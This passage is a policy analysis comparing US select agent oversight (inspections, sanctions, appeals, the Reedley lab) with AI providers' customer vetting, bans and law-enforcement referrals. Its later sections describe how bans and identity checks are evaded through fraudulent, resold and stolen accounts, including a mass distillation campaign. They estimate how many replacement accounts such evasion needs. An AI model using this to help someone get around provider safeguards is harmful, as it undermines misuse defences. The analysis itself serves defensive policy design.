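CDC and APHIS inspect select agent work and also do some of it in their own laboratories. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017) criticised the programme for not being structurally independent of all the laboratories it oversaw, and for not having assessed the risks this created. GAO also reported concerns that inspections might not focus on the most dangerous activities. In Great Britain, an independent health and safety agency oversees laboratories that work with pathogens.

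In response, APHIS and CDC agreed a procedure in December 2017 under which each leads inspections of the other's laboratories. An outside review in 2019 made eight more recommendations on independence. By September 2020 the programme was also scoring laboratories on their size, the agents they held and their past violations to decide which to inspect.

GAO has since closed all 11 of its recommendations as implemented, which means it was satisfied with the steps the agencies took. This does not make the programme fully independent, because each agency still knows that the other will inspect its laboratories, which might make both a little more forgiving.

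An AI provider that monitors its own customers is in a weaker position than CDC was in 2017, because it also earns money from them. Its staff may monitor customers very well, but outsiders have little way of knowing.

### What *Catching bugs* recommends

For *Catching bugs*, Anderson-Samways and Acharya drew on published research and interviewed three former CDC officials with experience as inspectors. They think the programme has made the country safer overall.

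Between January 2014 and December 2021, CDC's part of the programme received 113 requests about possible restricted experiments, which need special approval. Only 20 met the definition, and officials refused 8 of those because the results could have made a disease harder to control in people. The refusals show that the programme stopped some risky work, but not how much harm this prevented. The interviews are also limited evidence, because all three interviewees had worked for one of the agencies that run the programme.

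*Catching bugs* treats the select agent programme as a useful precedent for licensing AI. Most licences apply when a company sells or uses a product, whereas a laboratory must register before it begins research with a select agent. Anderson-Samways and Acharya suggest that, similarly, only developers of the riskiest AI models should need a licence during development.

Anderson-Samways and Acharya also think that government inspectors could do much of the checking. Most select agent inspectors have relevant advanced degrees, many of them doctorates, and most laboratory staff GAO interviewed thought the inspectors were generally competent. But one of the former officials said that some inspectors came straight from university and received only five days of training. Anderson-Samways and Acharya recommend continuing training and advice from outside experts. They admit that hiring would be harder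 for AI because private companies pay much more.

Anderson-Samways and Acharya mainly criticise the programme for relying too heavily on checklists. Checklists are clear and work well for known dangers with known precautions, but they work badly when experts disagree about whether something is dangerous, as experts often do about pathogens that nobody has made yet. The two prefer Canada's system, which also has a list of especially dangerous pathogens but requires a licence for work with many others. Canadian research laboratories must assess the risks of their own projects and explain how they will control those risks.

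Assessing risks case by case is also difficult. In 2010 a National Research Council committee considered whether the government could regulate organisms by dangerous features predicted from their genes, rather than by a list. It concluded that reliable predictions were decades away, and perhaps more than a century. Anderson-Samways and Acharya think new AI models' abilities may be similarly hard to predict. They therefore recommend combining checklists with individual risk assessments, and slowing or pausing development when nobody can tell whether a model is safe enough.

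This combination would suit customer vetting. A checklist is good enough to check whether a passport is genuine or a company exists, but deciding whether a project justifies access to a less restricted model takes judgement. If a provider used a checklist for both, customers would soon write project descriptions to satisfy it.

Anderson-Samways and Acharya suggest keeping tests of AI models secret and changing them often, so that developers cannot train a model to pass. They are less sure that surprise inspections would help, because a developer can train a model to look safe no matter when the inspector comes. Surprise inspections would be more useful for checking how a provider vets customers, because staff who process applications every day could easily be more careful during a week when they expected an inspector.

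### Outside checks on AI providers

The EU's powers come closest to those of a federal inspector. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a provider, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the provider to reduce a serious risk.

The Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, but it does not specifically require providers to identify their customers. A voluntary code written to help these providers comply mentions limiting access to vetted users as one possible safeguard. The Commission could therefore ask about vetting if a provider relied on it to keep a dangerous capability away from the public, but a provider that relied entirely on filters might never have to answer questions about vetting.

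Illinois now has an audit law for AI developers, and California has a registry of AI auditors. An audit can cover customer vetting if the developer's safety plan depends on it, but an auditor who looks only at model tests will not learn who the customers are. A registry makes auditors easier to find and hold to account, but it does not check providers.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to accepting them. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators who are there every day could see much more than an inspector who visits every 14 months. But Amodei proposed this as part of a plan to control the pace of AI development, so customer vetting was not its main purpose. A company can also withdraw a voluntary promise or limit what the evaluators see.

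These checks mainly concern the model and its developer, and they cover customer vetting only indirectly, if at all. Select agent inspections cover vetting much more directly, because inspectors can check that everyone who entered a laboratory had approval.

Checking a provider's vetting could be inexpensive. An inspector could take a random sample of approved customers and see whether the evidence in each file justified the decision. If 1% of approvals were plainly wrong, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. The inspector could also submit fake applications, without telling the staff who handle them, and see how many were approved.

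## Suspensions, bans, penalties and appeals

When a laboratory breaks the select agent rules, officials normally tell it to fix the problem. If that fails, they can stop its work and can also refer it for a fine or a criminal investigation. An AI provider can cut off a customer within seconds, but it cannot fine anyone or send anyone to prison. The select agent programme suspended no laboratories in 2024, while Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, probably very few of them because of biology.

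### How the pathogen sanctions escalate

Federal officials grade each breach by how much danger it creates. Leaving a name out of an emergency plan is a low-level breach. Failing to check the whole inventory when a lead scientist leaves is moderate, and letting someone without FBI approval handle an agent is serious. These examples come from the Federal Select Agent Program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions*, as of October 2020.

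| Sanction | What happens | Typical reason |
|---|---|---|
| Required correction | The laboratory fixes the problem | Any breach in an inspection report |
| Increased monitoring | Officials follow the repairs closely and may inspect again | Repeated breaches |
| Corrective action plan | The laboratory agrees a timetable and sends progress reports | Many breaches that it cannot fix within 30 days |
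| Partial suspension | Work stops with one agent, in one room or under one scientist | A danger that stopping this work would remove |
| Full suspension | All work stops, but the laboratory may keep its agents in secure storage | Imminent danger, or no responsible official |
| Revocation | The laboratory loses its registration | It will not or cannot comply, or it registered a false address |
| Civil penalty | The laboratory or person pays a fine | Serious breaches, including any that led to a full suspension |
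| Prosecution | A court may impose prison | Knowingly holding an agent without registration, for example |

A corrective action plan is voluntary, but a laboratory that refuses one and misses the 30-day limit risks suspension or revocation.

CDC and APHIS refer cases for fines rather than imposing the fines themselves. CDC refers its cases to the health department's inspector general, and the agriculture side refers its cases to APHIS's own investigators. The 2002 Act capped the civil penalty at $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an organisation, and inflation adjustments have since raised those caps to more than $400,000 and $800,000. The criminal penalty is up to ten years in prison for a restricted person who knowingly possesses a select agent, and up to five years for anyone else who knowingly possesses one without registration.

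Officials made little use of these measures in 2024. According to the Federal Select Agent Program, one laboratory began a corrective action plan, and another was already on one from 2020. No laboratory lost its registration, even temporarily. The programme referred one laboratory to APHIS's investigators over its inventory and records. It also notified the FBI of 14 security matters, most of them lost agents. Two others concerned agents that turned up outside registered rooms or were missing from the inventory, and one concerned a former employee associated with a loss.

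### Texas A&M and Thomas Butler

Texas A&M University received one of the programme's best-known penalties. In February 2006 one of its researchers caught brucellosis after cleaning a chamber used for experiments with airborne *Brucella*. The university should have told CDC immediately, but it waited more than a year, until after a small watchdog group, the Sunshine Project, had asked for its records. CDC had missed the infection during a routine inspection in 2006.

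CDC stopped the university's *Brucella* work in April 2007. In June it suspended all the university's work with select agents, after learning that three other workers had shown signs of exposure to the bacterium that causes Q fever. Investigators then found more breaches, including access by people without approval. In February 2008 the university agreed to pay $1 million to settle the case, twice the maximum penalty for a single violation at the time. The suspension probably hurt the university at least as much as the fine, and it also stopped the work of scientists who had done nothing wrong.

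In January 2003, Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University, told the university that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing. Under FBI questioning, he signed a statement that he had accidentally destroyed them. He later withdrew the statement, saying agents had pressured him. A jury acquitted him of lying about the vials but convicted him on 47 of 69 counts. Most of the 47 concerned payments for clinical trials that he had kept from his university, and three concerned a shipment of plague samples to Tanzania. He was sentenced to two years in prison.

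Many scientists thought the prosecution was disproportionate and warned that others would stop reporting missing samples. The government replied, fairly, that reporting one problem should not give a researcher immunity for fraud. But investigators would probably never have looked at this researcher's finances if he had not reported the missing samples. OpenAI's trusted biology customers, who have to report suspected misuse, might reasonably want to know whether reporting will count in their favour.

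### What a year without suspensions can mean

The Federal Select Agent Program treats the small number of compliance problems in its 2024 report as evidence that most laboratories follow the rules. That may well be true, but there would also be no suspensions if inspectors missed breaches, let them pass, or caught problems early enough for laboratories to fix them before anyone considered a suspension.

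Better data could help distinguish lenient enforcement from good compliance by laboratories. If inspectors found 100 serious breaches in a year and suspended nobody, they would look lenient, but if they found only two, the laboratories would look good. If early correction works, a problem in one inspection report should be gone by the next visit, so the share of repeated breaches would help show whether it does. Data on who finds the worst problems first would also help. Outsiders did at Texas A&M and Dugway, but people remember those cases because they went wrong, and two cases cannot show how often inspectors miss something.

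Early correction probably explains much of this. Many of the breaches on the programme's list, such as an inadequate sign or an incomplete plan, are too minor to justify closing a laboratory.

### How AI providers escalate

Refusing a request is the mildest step an AI provider can take, and it affects only that request. OpenAI is adding stronger measures for conversations about violence. TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT, stretta sui contenuti violenti e tutele per i minori* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation automatically in serious cases, and that OpenAI may temporarily suspend the account if this keeps happening.

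OpenAI has a similar sequence for child sexual abuse material. According to *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (The Indian Express, 2026), a user who tries to generate it sees a warning that points to specialised support and loses access to their account for 24 hours. Repeated violations lead to a permanent ban.

Businesses can get a warning too. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, warnings to API customers depend on the amount of violating behaviour across the whole API account. Under OpenAI's developer guidance at the launch of GPT-5, an organisation whose requests repeatedly crossed OpenAI's safety thresholds received an email, and if the requests continued, usually for seven days, it lost access to GPT-5 but not to OpenAI's other models. This resembles a partial suspension. If the customer had attached a code to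 each user's requests, OpenAI could cut off one user without affecting the others.

A ban is the provider's equivalent of revocation. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says the company aims to revoke access immediately once it finds a serious enough offence. The company may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones.

Anthropic can put a whole organisation on hold for unusual activity, even if a member's account is in good standing. Any member can then request a review. Such a hold is sensible if someone has stolen the organisation's key, but rather crude if one employee has misbehaved. A university with 5,000 users would have good reason to ask the provider to suspend one person or laboratory first.

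### What the ban totals contain

Anthropic publishes the number of bans it issues every six months. *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately* reports 1.45 million bans for late 2025, citing an Anthropic page from January 2026.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals as a share of bans | Reversals as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
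| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

The figures were lower in the first half of 2025, when Anthropic reported 690,000 bans and 35,000 appeals. Between late 2025 and early 2026, bans rose almost eightfold and reversals about 25-fold. The totals do not show whether Anthropic became more careless, became more willing to admit mistakes, or started banning people for reasons that are easier to get wrong.

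Anthropic's ban totals combine breaches of the usage policy, breaches of the terms of service and accounts opened from unsupported countries. A ban for seeking help with a nerve agent counts the same as a ban for signing up from an unsupported country. A person or program that opens 1,000 accounts could add 1,000 to the total. Anthropic does not give a figure for biology. The only separate safety figure alongside the bans is 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for missing and exploited children. Even if each report led to a separate ban, these would make up about 0.1% of the total.

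OpenAI's threat reports describe cases instead of giving totals, though *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks disrupted since February 2024. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two groups of accounts, probably run from China, that produced posts about data centres and tariffs. *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) covers fraudsters in Cambodia.

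The October report covered a Russian operation that ran a fake think-tank in Latin America and an Iranian one that used invented journalists. OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts it had banned in either case, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. None of these 2026 cases involved biology. They show that OpenAI investigates some groups carefully, but they can't be used to estimate how often people ask its models for help making a weapon.

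### When a provider tells the police

A ban cuts off a person's access to one service but does not prevent them from doing harm. In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a Canadian teenager. Staff reviewed and banned the account but did not tell the police. In February 2026, according to Canadian police, Van Rootselaar killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026).

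O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government that staff had not seen the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI's rules required for a referral. OpenAI had since loosened those rules, and she wrote that it would now refer the same account. She also disclosed that the killer had used a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI found only after the killer's name became public. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September over its failure to alert the police, according to *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes* (2026).

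Even in hindsight, it is hard to judge whether OpenAI should have called the police, because nobody outside the company knows how many similar accounts it had banned whose owners never hurt anyone. Every referral also discloses a private conversation to the police. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, or about one for every six million weekly users. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline for comparison. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 and update it every six months, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* (2026). The number of referrals would be much more informative if the report also gave the number of cases reviewed and what the police found.

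The select agent programme reports far less alarming matters to the FBI than AI providers report to the police, which is practical because it oversees so few laboratories. An AI provider that reported every odd question about a virus would overwhelm the police with reports of harmless questions.

Still, a test of imminent harm is badly suited to biology. Someone trying to grow a pathogen may be months or years from hurting anybody, so even a very serious conversation may not suggest imminent violence. OpenAI now accepts that a user may not mention a target, means or timing, but its published rule still requires an "imminent and credible risk". For biological weapons, it would be better to consider how credible the intent is and how much progress the person has made, without requiring that an attack be close.

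American law requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material they find, which is why Anthropic has such an exact count. No similar federal law requires them to report a user who seems to be planning a biological weapon, so providers largely decide for themselves what to report.

### Notice, reasons and appeals

A laboratory or scientist who loses access to select agents has clearer rights than someone who loses an AI account.

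| | Select agents | AI accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A formal letter | Sometimes a warning first, but a ban can come without one |
| Reasons | Specific breaches, or one of the statutory bars | A policy or terms violation, with varying detail |
| Time to appeal | 30 days for a laboratory, 180 days for a person | Anthropic's guidance states no limit |
| Who decides | The health or agriculture department | The provider that imposed the ban |
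| Next step | A federal court | Usually none that is practical, though some European users may have an outside body |
| Recent results | None of 4 appeals by restricted persons succeeded in 2024 | 42,000 reversals against 398,000 appeals at Anthropic in early 2026 |

Anthropic's users appeal through a form that they can open only while logged in to the banned account. Anthropic sets no deadline for its decision and warns that replies are slower than usual. The workload is one reason, since reviewing the 398,000 appeals would have occupied about 100 people full-time for the half-year if each took 15 minutes.

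ConductAtlas, a site that comments on companies' terms, notes that OpenAI can end access on a "reasonable belief", a term its policy does not define further. It adds that the EU's Digital Services Act may give European users the right to receive notice, complain internally and take the dispute to an outside body. But the Act may not cover everything a chatbot does. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) applies to only some features of Claude.ai.

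Four appeals are far too few to show that Anthropic reverses a larger share of its decisions than the government does. If the programme reversed 10.6% of findings on average, as Anthropic did, there would still be a 64% chance of all four people losing. Their cases also depended mostly on public records, and the FBI is more likely to be right about whether a person has a disqualifying conviction than a classifier is about what somebody meant by a question.

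The share of all bans that were wrong could be lower or higher than 10.6%. People who think they were banned unfairly are more likely to appeal, which would make the true share lower, but some wrongly banned users give up or never see the form, which would make it higher. A provider could find out by having staff re-examine a random sample of bans that nobody appealed. This would cost little and would measure the quality of enforcement much better than the number of reversals does.

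### Sharing lists of banned users

An AI company's ban ends only that company's contract with the user, so someone whom Anthropic bans can become an OpenAI customer the same day. A restricted person cannot lawfully possess a select agent at any laboratory in the United States, even after changing employers. The statutory bar is narrower in one way, because a restricted person can still work with unlisted germs, whereas a banned AI user loses the company's help with all tasks, including those unrelated to biology.

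AI companies could close part of this gap by sharing lists of people they have banned. The security case is fairly strong. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that malicious users may turn to different AI models at different stages of their work, so each provider may see only a harmless-looking part of it. OpenAI also caught a probable Russian influence operation returning after an earlier ban. Sharing already works in other areas. For example, OpenAI's investigation of the Cambodian fraudsters began with a lead from WhatsApp.

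Child safety has a more organised precedent. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* cites Lantern, a programme in which technology companies share signals about suspicious accounts, such as email addresses or usernames. A signal does not oblige the company receiving it to ban anyone, and each company is supposed to investigate before it acts.

Privacy is a serious objection. An entry on a biological weapons list would be a damaging accusation, often based on a private conversation, and a leak could end a scientist's career. European data protection law also restricts how private companies handle information about criminal offences. Providers could reduce these risks by sharing only coded passport numbers, so that a company would learn about a person only when that person applied to it. They could withhold the conversation unless there was a match. But coded numbers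 are not anonymous, since anyone who guesses the original number can check whether it is on the list.

Competition law is a smaller obstacle to sharing information about customers than it may seem. If the leading AI companies agreed that none of them would serve a listed customer, a court might treat this as an illegal boycott. Sharing facts and letting each company decide for itself is much safer. In a 1925 case about cement manufacturers, the US Supreme Court allowed competitors to exchange information that helped them avoid fraudulent customers. The companies would still need to keep prices and business plans out of the exchange, and small rivals should be able to join on the same terms.

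The most worrying problem with sharing bans is that people could be listed by mistake. If Anthropic had shared every ban from early 2026, other providers would have received 11.4 million entries. Most would have been useless for biosecurity, and at least 42,000 would have been mistakes by Anthropic's own account. Someone who now wrongly loses access to one service could then lose access to all of them. The error might also become harder to correct, because each provider could point to another's decision.

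A list limited to biology could avoid most of this. A provider would add someone only after a relevant expert had read the case and any prompt appeal had failed. Entries would expire, and listed people would normally be notified and could complain to a body outside the companies. In Britain, banks and other firms already share a database of suspected fraudsters run by Cifas, a non-profit body, and people can see and challenge their own records. A biology list would need an exception for cases where notifying someone could harm a police investigation, and an outsider would check that companies did not overuse it.

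When a laboratory in the select agent programme ends someone's access, its responsible official must tell CDC or APHIS and give the reason. This is useful because a central body can judge the information, and laboratories do not have to circulate a blacklist among themselves. AI providers could set up something similar, but it would be only as good as their identity checks, and a list of email addresses would stop almost nobody.

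### Which sanctions work without new law

Providers can already copy most of the milder select agent sanctions through their contracts. The corrective action plan would suit an organisation with access to a less restricted biology model. If a university failed to remove former staff from its list of users, the provider could give it 30 days to do so, without suspending anyone's access, and then check the result. If one of the university's scientists asked for help with something that looked like a weapon, the provider should suspend that person immediately and investigate afterwards, because it cannot take back an answer.

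Temporary suspension is, if anything, easier for an AI provider than for CDC, because the provider can restore an account as quickly as it closed it. A short suspension with a fast human review is therefore a better first response to an ambiguous case than a permanent ban with a slow appeal. The provider would have to promise a decision within a few days, at least to customers it has already vetted.

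Fines would be difficult to carry over from select agent registration to AI services. American courts generally refuse to enforce contract terms meant to punish, so an AI provider could perhaps recover the cost of an investigation but could not charge a university $1 million as a deterrent. Such a fine would require a statute and a public body to apply it.

Federal law already makes it a crime to develop a biological weapon or attempt to, with or without AI. Lying to CDC is a crime in itself, unlike lying to a private company, but prosecutors might be able to charge someone with wire fraud for using false credentials to get access to a restricted model. It is less clear that they could if the person paid full price. Wire fraud was one of the offences for which a court convicted Larry Wayne Harris in the 1990s.

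Congress would have to pass a law to bar a person from every AI provider or to make providers report suspected weapons work. The reporting duty seems the better place to start, because it would set the same threshold for every company and would not require the government to decide in advance who may use a chatbot.

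## Fake and resold accounts compared with unregistered pathogen stocks

Some people evade AI identity checks or select agent registration by lying, using somebody else's approval or never applying. Someone evading an AI provider's checks usually still needs an account, which leaves a record of requests on the provider's computers. An unregistered stock of a pathogen or toxin, however, can sit in a freezer for decades without leaving any record.

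### The February 2026 campaigns to copy Claude

The largest documented case of fraudulent accounts was unrelated to biology. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek.

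The laboratories tried to copy Claude's skill at reasoning, programming and using software tools through distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. AI companies often do this with their own models, but Anthropic said these campaigns broke its terms of service and its restrictions on access from China. The case is therefore good evidence of how many accounts a determined organisation can run, but it can't be used to estimate how often people try to get help with a weapon.

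Anthropic can count exchanges and accounts fairly easily, but linking them to particular laboratories is harder. It claimed "high confidence" in those links but did not publish the underlying records. Anthropic also competes with the three laboratories and supports the export controls that it says such campaigns undermine.

The laboratories got access through commercial resellers. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and when Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. By then, MiniMax had moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

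Anthropic responded partly by tightening verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it said fraudsters exploited most often. A scheme that gives biologists better access could attract the same kind of fraud.

### Five kinds of evasion and their pathogen counterparts

Most ways of evading an AI provider have a counterpart in the select agent programme, but the two rarely match exactly.

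| AI service | Select agents | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| False identity | Registering under a false name or address | Inspectors visit the laboratory |
| A real person fronting for someone else | An approved scientist obtaining an agent for someone without approval | The scientist has to hand over material |
| Stolen credentials | Theft from a registered laboratory | The provider can cancel a stolen key |
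| Resale | An undeclared transfer | One reseller can serve thousands of people at once |
| Misuse by an approved customer | Misuse by an insider | The provider can read what the customer asks |
| None, if the model stays on the provider's computers | An unregistered stock | An AI customer never holds the model |

Fronting is especially hard to count because the document and the face are both genuine. The provider correctly identifies the person who passes the check, but someone else uses the account.

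A scientist whom the FBI has refused would probably find it harder to reapply under a new name than a banned AI customer would, because the FBI has the scientist's fingerprints.

Identity checks are least effective against insiders. If the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins sent the anthrax letters, they came from a man whose name and job were never in doubt.

### Stolen credentials and unofficial resale

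In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in federal court in Virginia. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, they belonged to a network that used customers' exposed credentials to get into AI services, altered what the services would do and resold access. Some buyers made sexual images of celebrities without their consent. The court let Microsoft seize a website the network depended on. Microsoft later named four people, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing criminal referrals.

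Identity checks on the customers would not have prevented this, because the customers were genuine. The legal action caused trouble for the network, and some members began blaming each other. But identifying a handful of people took a lawsuit, a seizure and an investigation across several countries, so a provider could not do this for every stolen key.

The theft of an API key can be harder to notice than the theft of a whole vial from a registered laboratory, because the vial is missing afterward but a copied key is still there. The customer may notice only when the bill arrives. The provider can then revoke the key in seconds, while a stolen culture can keep growing.

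Resale is much more common than the court cases suggest, and most of the buyers that researchers have traced look harmless. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 92 research projects from two 2024 conferences that used AI models through an API. Of these, 21 (23%) used at least one unofficial resale service. The study also identified 17 such services in 187 academic papers. Most of those papers' authors worked in places such as China, where the official services are restricted.

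Operators whose identities were unclear ran 15 of the 17 services, and four services had closed by the time Zhang and colleagues wrote up their results. An AI provider that bans every customer of such a service will mostly ban people who wanted ordinary help but were in a country it doesn't serve or were looking for a lower price.

Buyers may not get the model they paid for. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 model connections at three of the services, and 11 failed a test that compares a model's answers with those expected from the real one. On medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official service and about 37% through the unofficial ones. These results cover only three of the 17 services, and the tests cannot prove which model was running.

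A later study, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion more cautiously. Wu and colleagues tested 20 services that resold GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. The answers differed from the official model's at seven of the ten services charging less than the official price, and at two of the ten charging the same or more. They did not choose the services at random, and the gap between the price groups could be chance (p = 0.07). They also did not show that the services were unauthorised. When they repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later, seven of the 35 combinations of service and model had changed from matching the official model to differing from it, or the reverse.

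This unreliability matters to someone seeking help with a weapon. A novice who needs an AI model because they do not understand the biology would struggle to notice that an answer came from a weaker model. The reseller can also read every request, so the buyer has to trust a stranger who might keep a copy. However, resale does hide the buyer from the provider. If the request reaches the real model, the provider's misuse classifiers still screen it, but any ban applies to the reseller's account and the buyer can go elsewhere.

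An undeclared pathogen transfer also hides the recipient from the regulator. The sender usually has more to lose than an AI reseller, because a registered scientist who passes on a vial risks prosecution and the loss of their career, while a reseller who loses an account may only have to open another.

### How much replacement accounts help

Suppose each exchange with a model has a probability *p* of triggering a ban, independently of the others. An account then lasts 1/*p* exchanges on average. If *p* is 1%, an account lasts an average of 100 exchanges, and ten accounts used one after another would provide about 1,000.

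The Claude campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges per account, according to the reported figures. If Anthropic eventually banned every account, each because of a single exchange, *p* would be about 0.15%. If it banned only half of them, *p* would be half as large. These calculations are only illustrations, since Anthropic did not say how many accounts it banned or what led to each ban.

By the same formula, someone who wants *k* answers and receives each one before any ban takes effect will need 1 + (*k* − 1)*p* accounts on average. The table compares a campaign of 16 million exchanges with a person who wants 20 answers.

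| Chance that an exchange triggers a ban | Average life of an account | Accounts for 16 million exchanges | Accounts for 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 667 exchanges | 24,000 | 1.03 |
| 1% | 100 exchanges | 160,000 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 10 exchanges | 1.6 million | 2.9 |

Raising *p* from 0.15% to 10% would force the campaign to find more than 1.5 million extra accounts, while the person who wants 20 answers would need about two more. At a *p* of 1%, that person would have an 83% chance of getting all 20 answers from the first account.

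Banning accounts after misuse is therefore a reasonable defence against copying a model, but a poor one against someone who needs a few dangerous facts, because only blocking the answer would stop them.

In practice, *p* varies between users. A question about making a pathogen more deadly should be much more likely to trigger a ban than a request to fix some code, so the person in the example might face a *p* well above 10%. Accounts in a large campaign also resemble each other, which can let a provider close many of them at once. Anthropic, for example, noticed shared payment methods and coordinated timing among DeepSeek's accounts. Someone with one account and 20 questions creates no such pattern.

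### What an identity check adds to the price

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), a study of a marketplace where software can hire people, gives a price of $12 to $15 for each account a hired person creates. The figure comes from a scenario that combines separate observations from the study, and it is not specific to AI services. At $15 per account, 24,000 accounts would cost $360,000, or a little over two cents for each of the 16 million exchanges.

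An identity check raises this price because someone has to supply a convincing document and often a face. No good public figure exists for the price of an AI account that has passed such a check, so suppose it is $200. The campaign's 24,000 accounts would then cost $4.8 million, or 30 cents per exchange. Under a limit like OpenAI's of one verification per person, the campaign would also need 24,000 different people.

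A large campaign costs roughly the number of exchanges times the chance of a ban (*p*) times the price of an account, so doubling either *p* or the price doubles the cost. But a person who needs only 20 answers would pay about $200 instead of $15, which is unlikely to stop anyone planning a mass killing.

Someone with a clean record may not have to pay anything to pass an identity check, because they can use their own passport. The check still adds risk for them, and it makes a second account harder to get, because they would need a false document or an accomplice who might talk. The check is therefore more useful after a ban than before one, if the provider keeps a record of whom it has banned.

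Resale weakens this effect, since a reseller can spread the cost of one verified account over many customers. Resale should matter less for restricted biology models, because an organisation that has to name its users and describe its project will find it harder to explain questions from hundreds of strangers.

### The unlicensed laboratory in Reedley

In December 2022 Jesalyn Harper, a code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, discovered the best-known unlicensed laboratory of recent years in the United States after she saw a garden hose sticking out of a hole in the wall of a supposedly vacant warehouse. According to *Investigation Into the Reedley Biolab*, by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, she found freezers, thousands of vials and about 1,000 laboratory mice. Many of the vials had no labels, and others were labeled in a code for which officials never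 found the full key.

Jia Bei Zhu, who ran the laboratory, was a Chinese citizen wanted in Canada. When investigators from CDC and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) met him in May 2023, he gave them a false name, according to KTNV's *Man with ties to Las Vegas biolab found guilty*. Investigators also say he entered the United States unlawfully. If so, he was probably a restricted person, and the FBI would have had a good chance of learning this from his fingerprints. But he never applied for select agent registration, so the FBI never checked them.

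Federal agencies and the House committee still disagree about how dangerous the laboratory was. CDC staff listed at least 20 potentially infectious agents from the labels. In its *Select Committee In-Depth Video Outlining Investigation into Biolab in Reedley California*, the committee complains that CDC refused to test any samples, even though the city had offered to pay. Newsweek named some of the agents on CDC's list, including HIV, malaria, hepatitis B and C, dengue and SARS-CoV-2. It also relayed the committee's complaint about a refrigerator labelled "Ebola", whose contents were sent to be destroyed before anyone had identified them.

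The FDA, CDC and FBI concluded that the material came from a failed attempt to make COVID tests and "did not pose any risk to humans", according to a prosecutors' statement reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Reedley biolab operator convicted* (2026).

Neither side can prove its case. None of the agents Newsweek named is a select agent, so a laboratory could lawfully have held all of them without registering. The committee confuses two viruses when it objects that CDC left vials labelled "COVID" untested even though "SARS-CoV" is a select agent. The listed virus caused the 2003 SARS outbreak, not COVID-19.

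However, nobody could tell from labels what was in vials that were unlabeled or labeled in code, so the agencies' assurance goes further than the evidence. Ebola virus would have been a Tier 1 agent, but a word on a refrigerator is weak evidence that the virus was inside. Testing might have settled much of this, but state health officials were due to destroy the remaining materials on 9 November 2026, according to KMJ's *Remaining Materials Inside Illegal Reedley Bio Lab To Be Destroyed Today* (2026), after which testing them would be impossible.

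In May 2026 a jury convicted Zhu on all 12 counts. The counts concerned selling more than a million COVID tests and lying to the FDA, according to *Guilty Verdict for California Biolab Operator*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of California. None was for possessing a pathogen; as with Larry Wayne Harris in the 1990s, fraud was easier to charge.

Zhu faces up to 31 years in prison but had not been sentenced by late October. ABC30's *Reedley biolab case remains unresolved as Zhu sentencing is delayed* (2026) reported that the court had postponed the August hearing to allow a motion for a new trial, and KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026) reported another delay in October.

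Investigators searched a suspected second laboratory in the garage of a Las Vegas house in early 2026, after a tip from someone who had worked at the house. The local sheriff said the material was consistent with what Reedley officials had found. Zhu faces no charge over that site, and his lawyer denies that Zhu was involved in a laboratory there.

A hose led to the discovery of one of these sites and a tip led to the other, and neither discovery depended on the select agent programme. Its inspectors visit registered laboratories, so they have no routine way of finding anyone who never registers. Zhu's business had been inspected earlier, at its previous site in Fresno, but only because a dissatisfied customer had sued and a court ordered the inspection.

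### The forgotten smallpox vials

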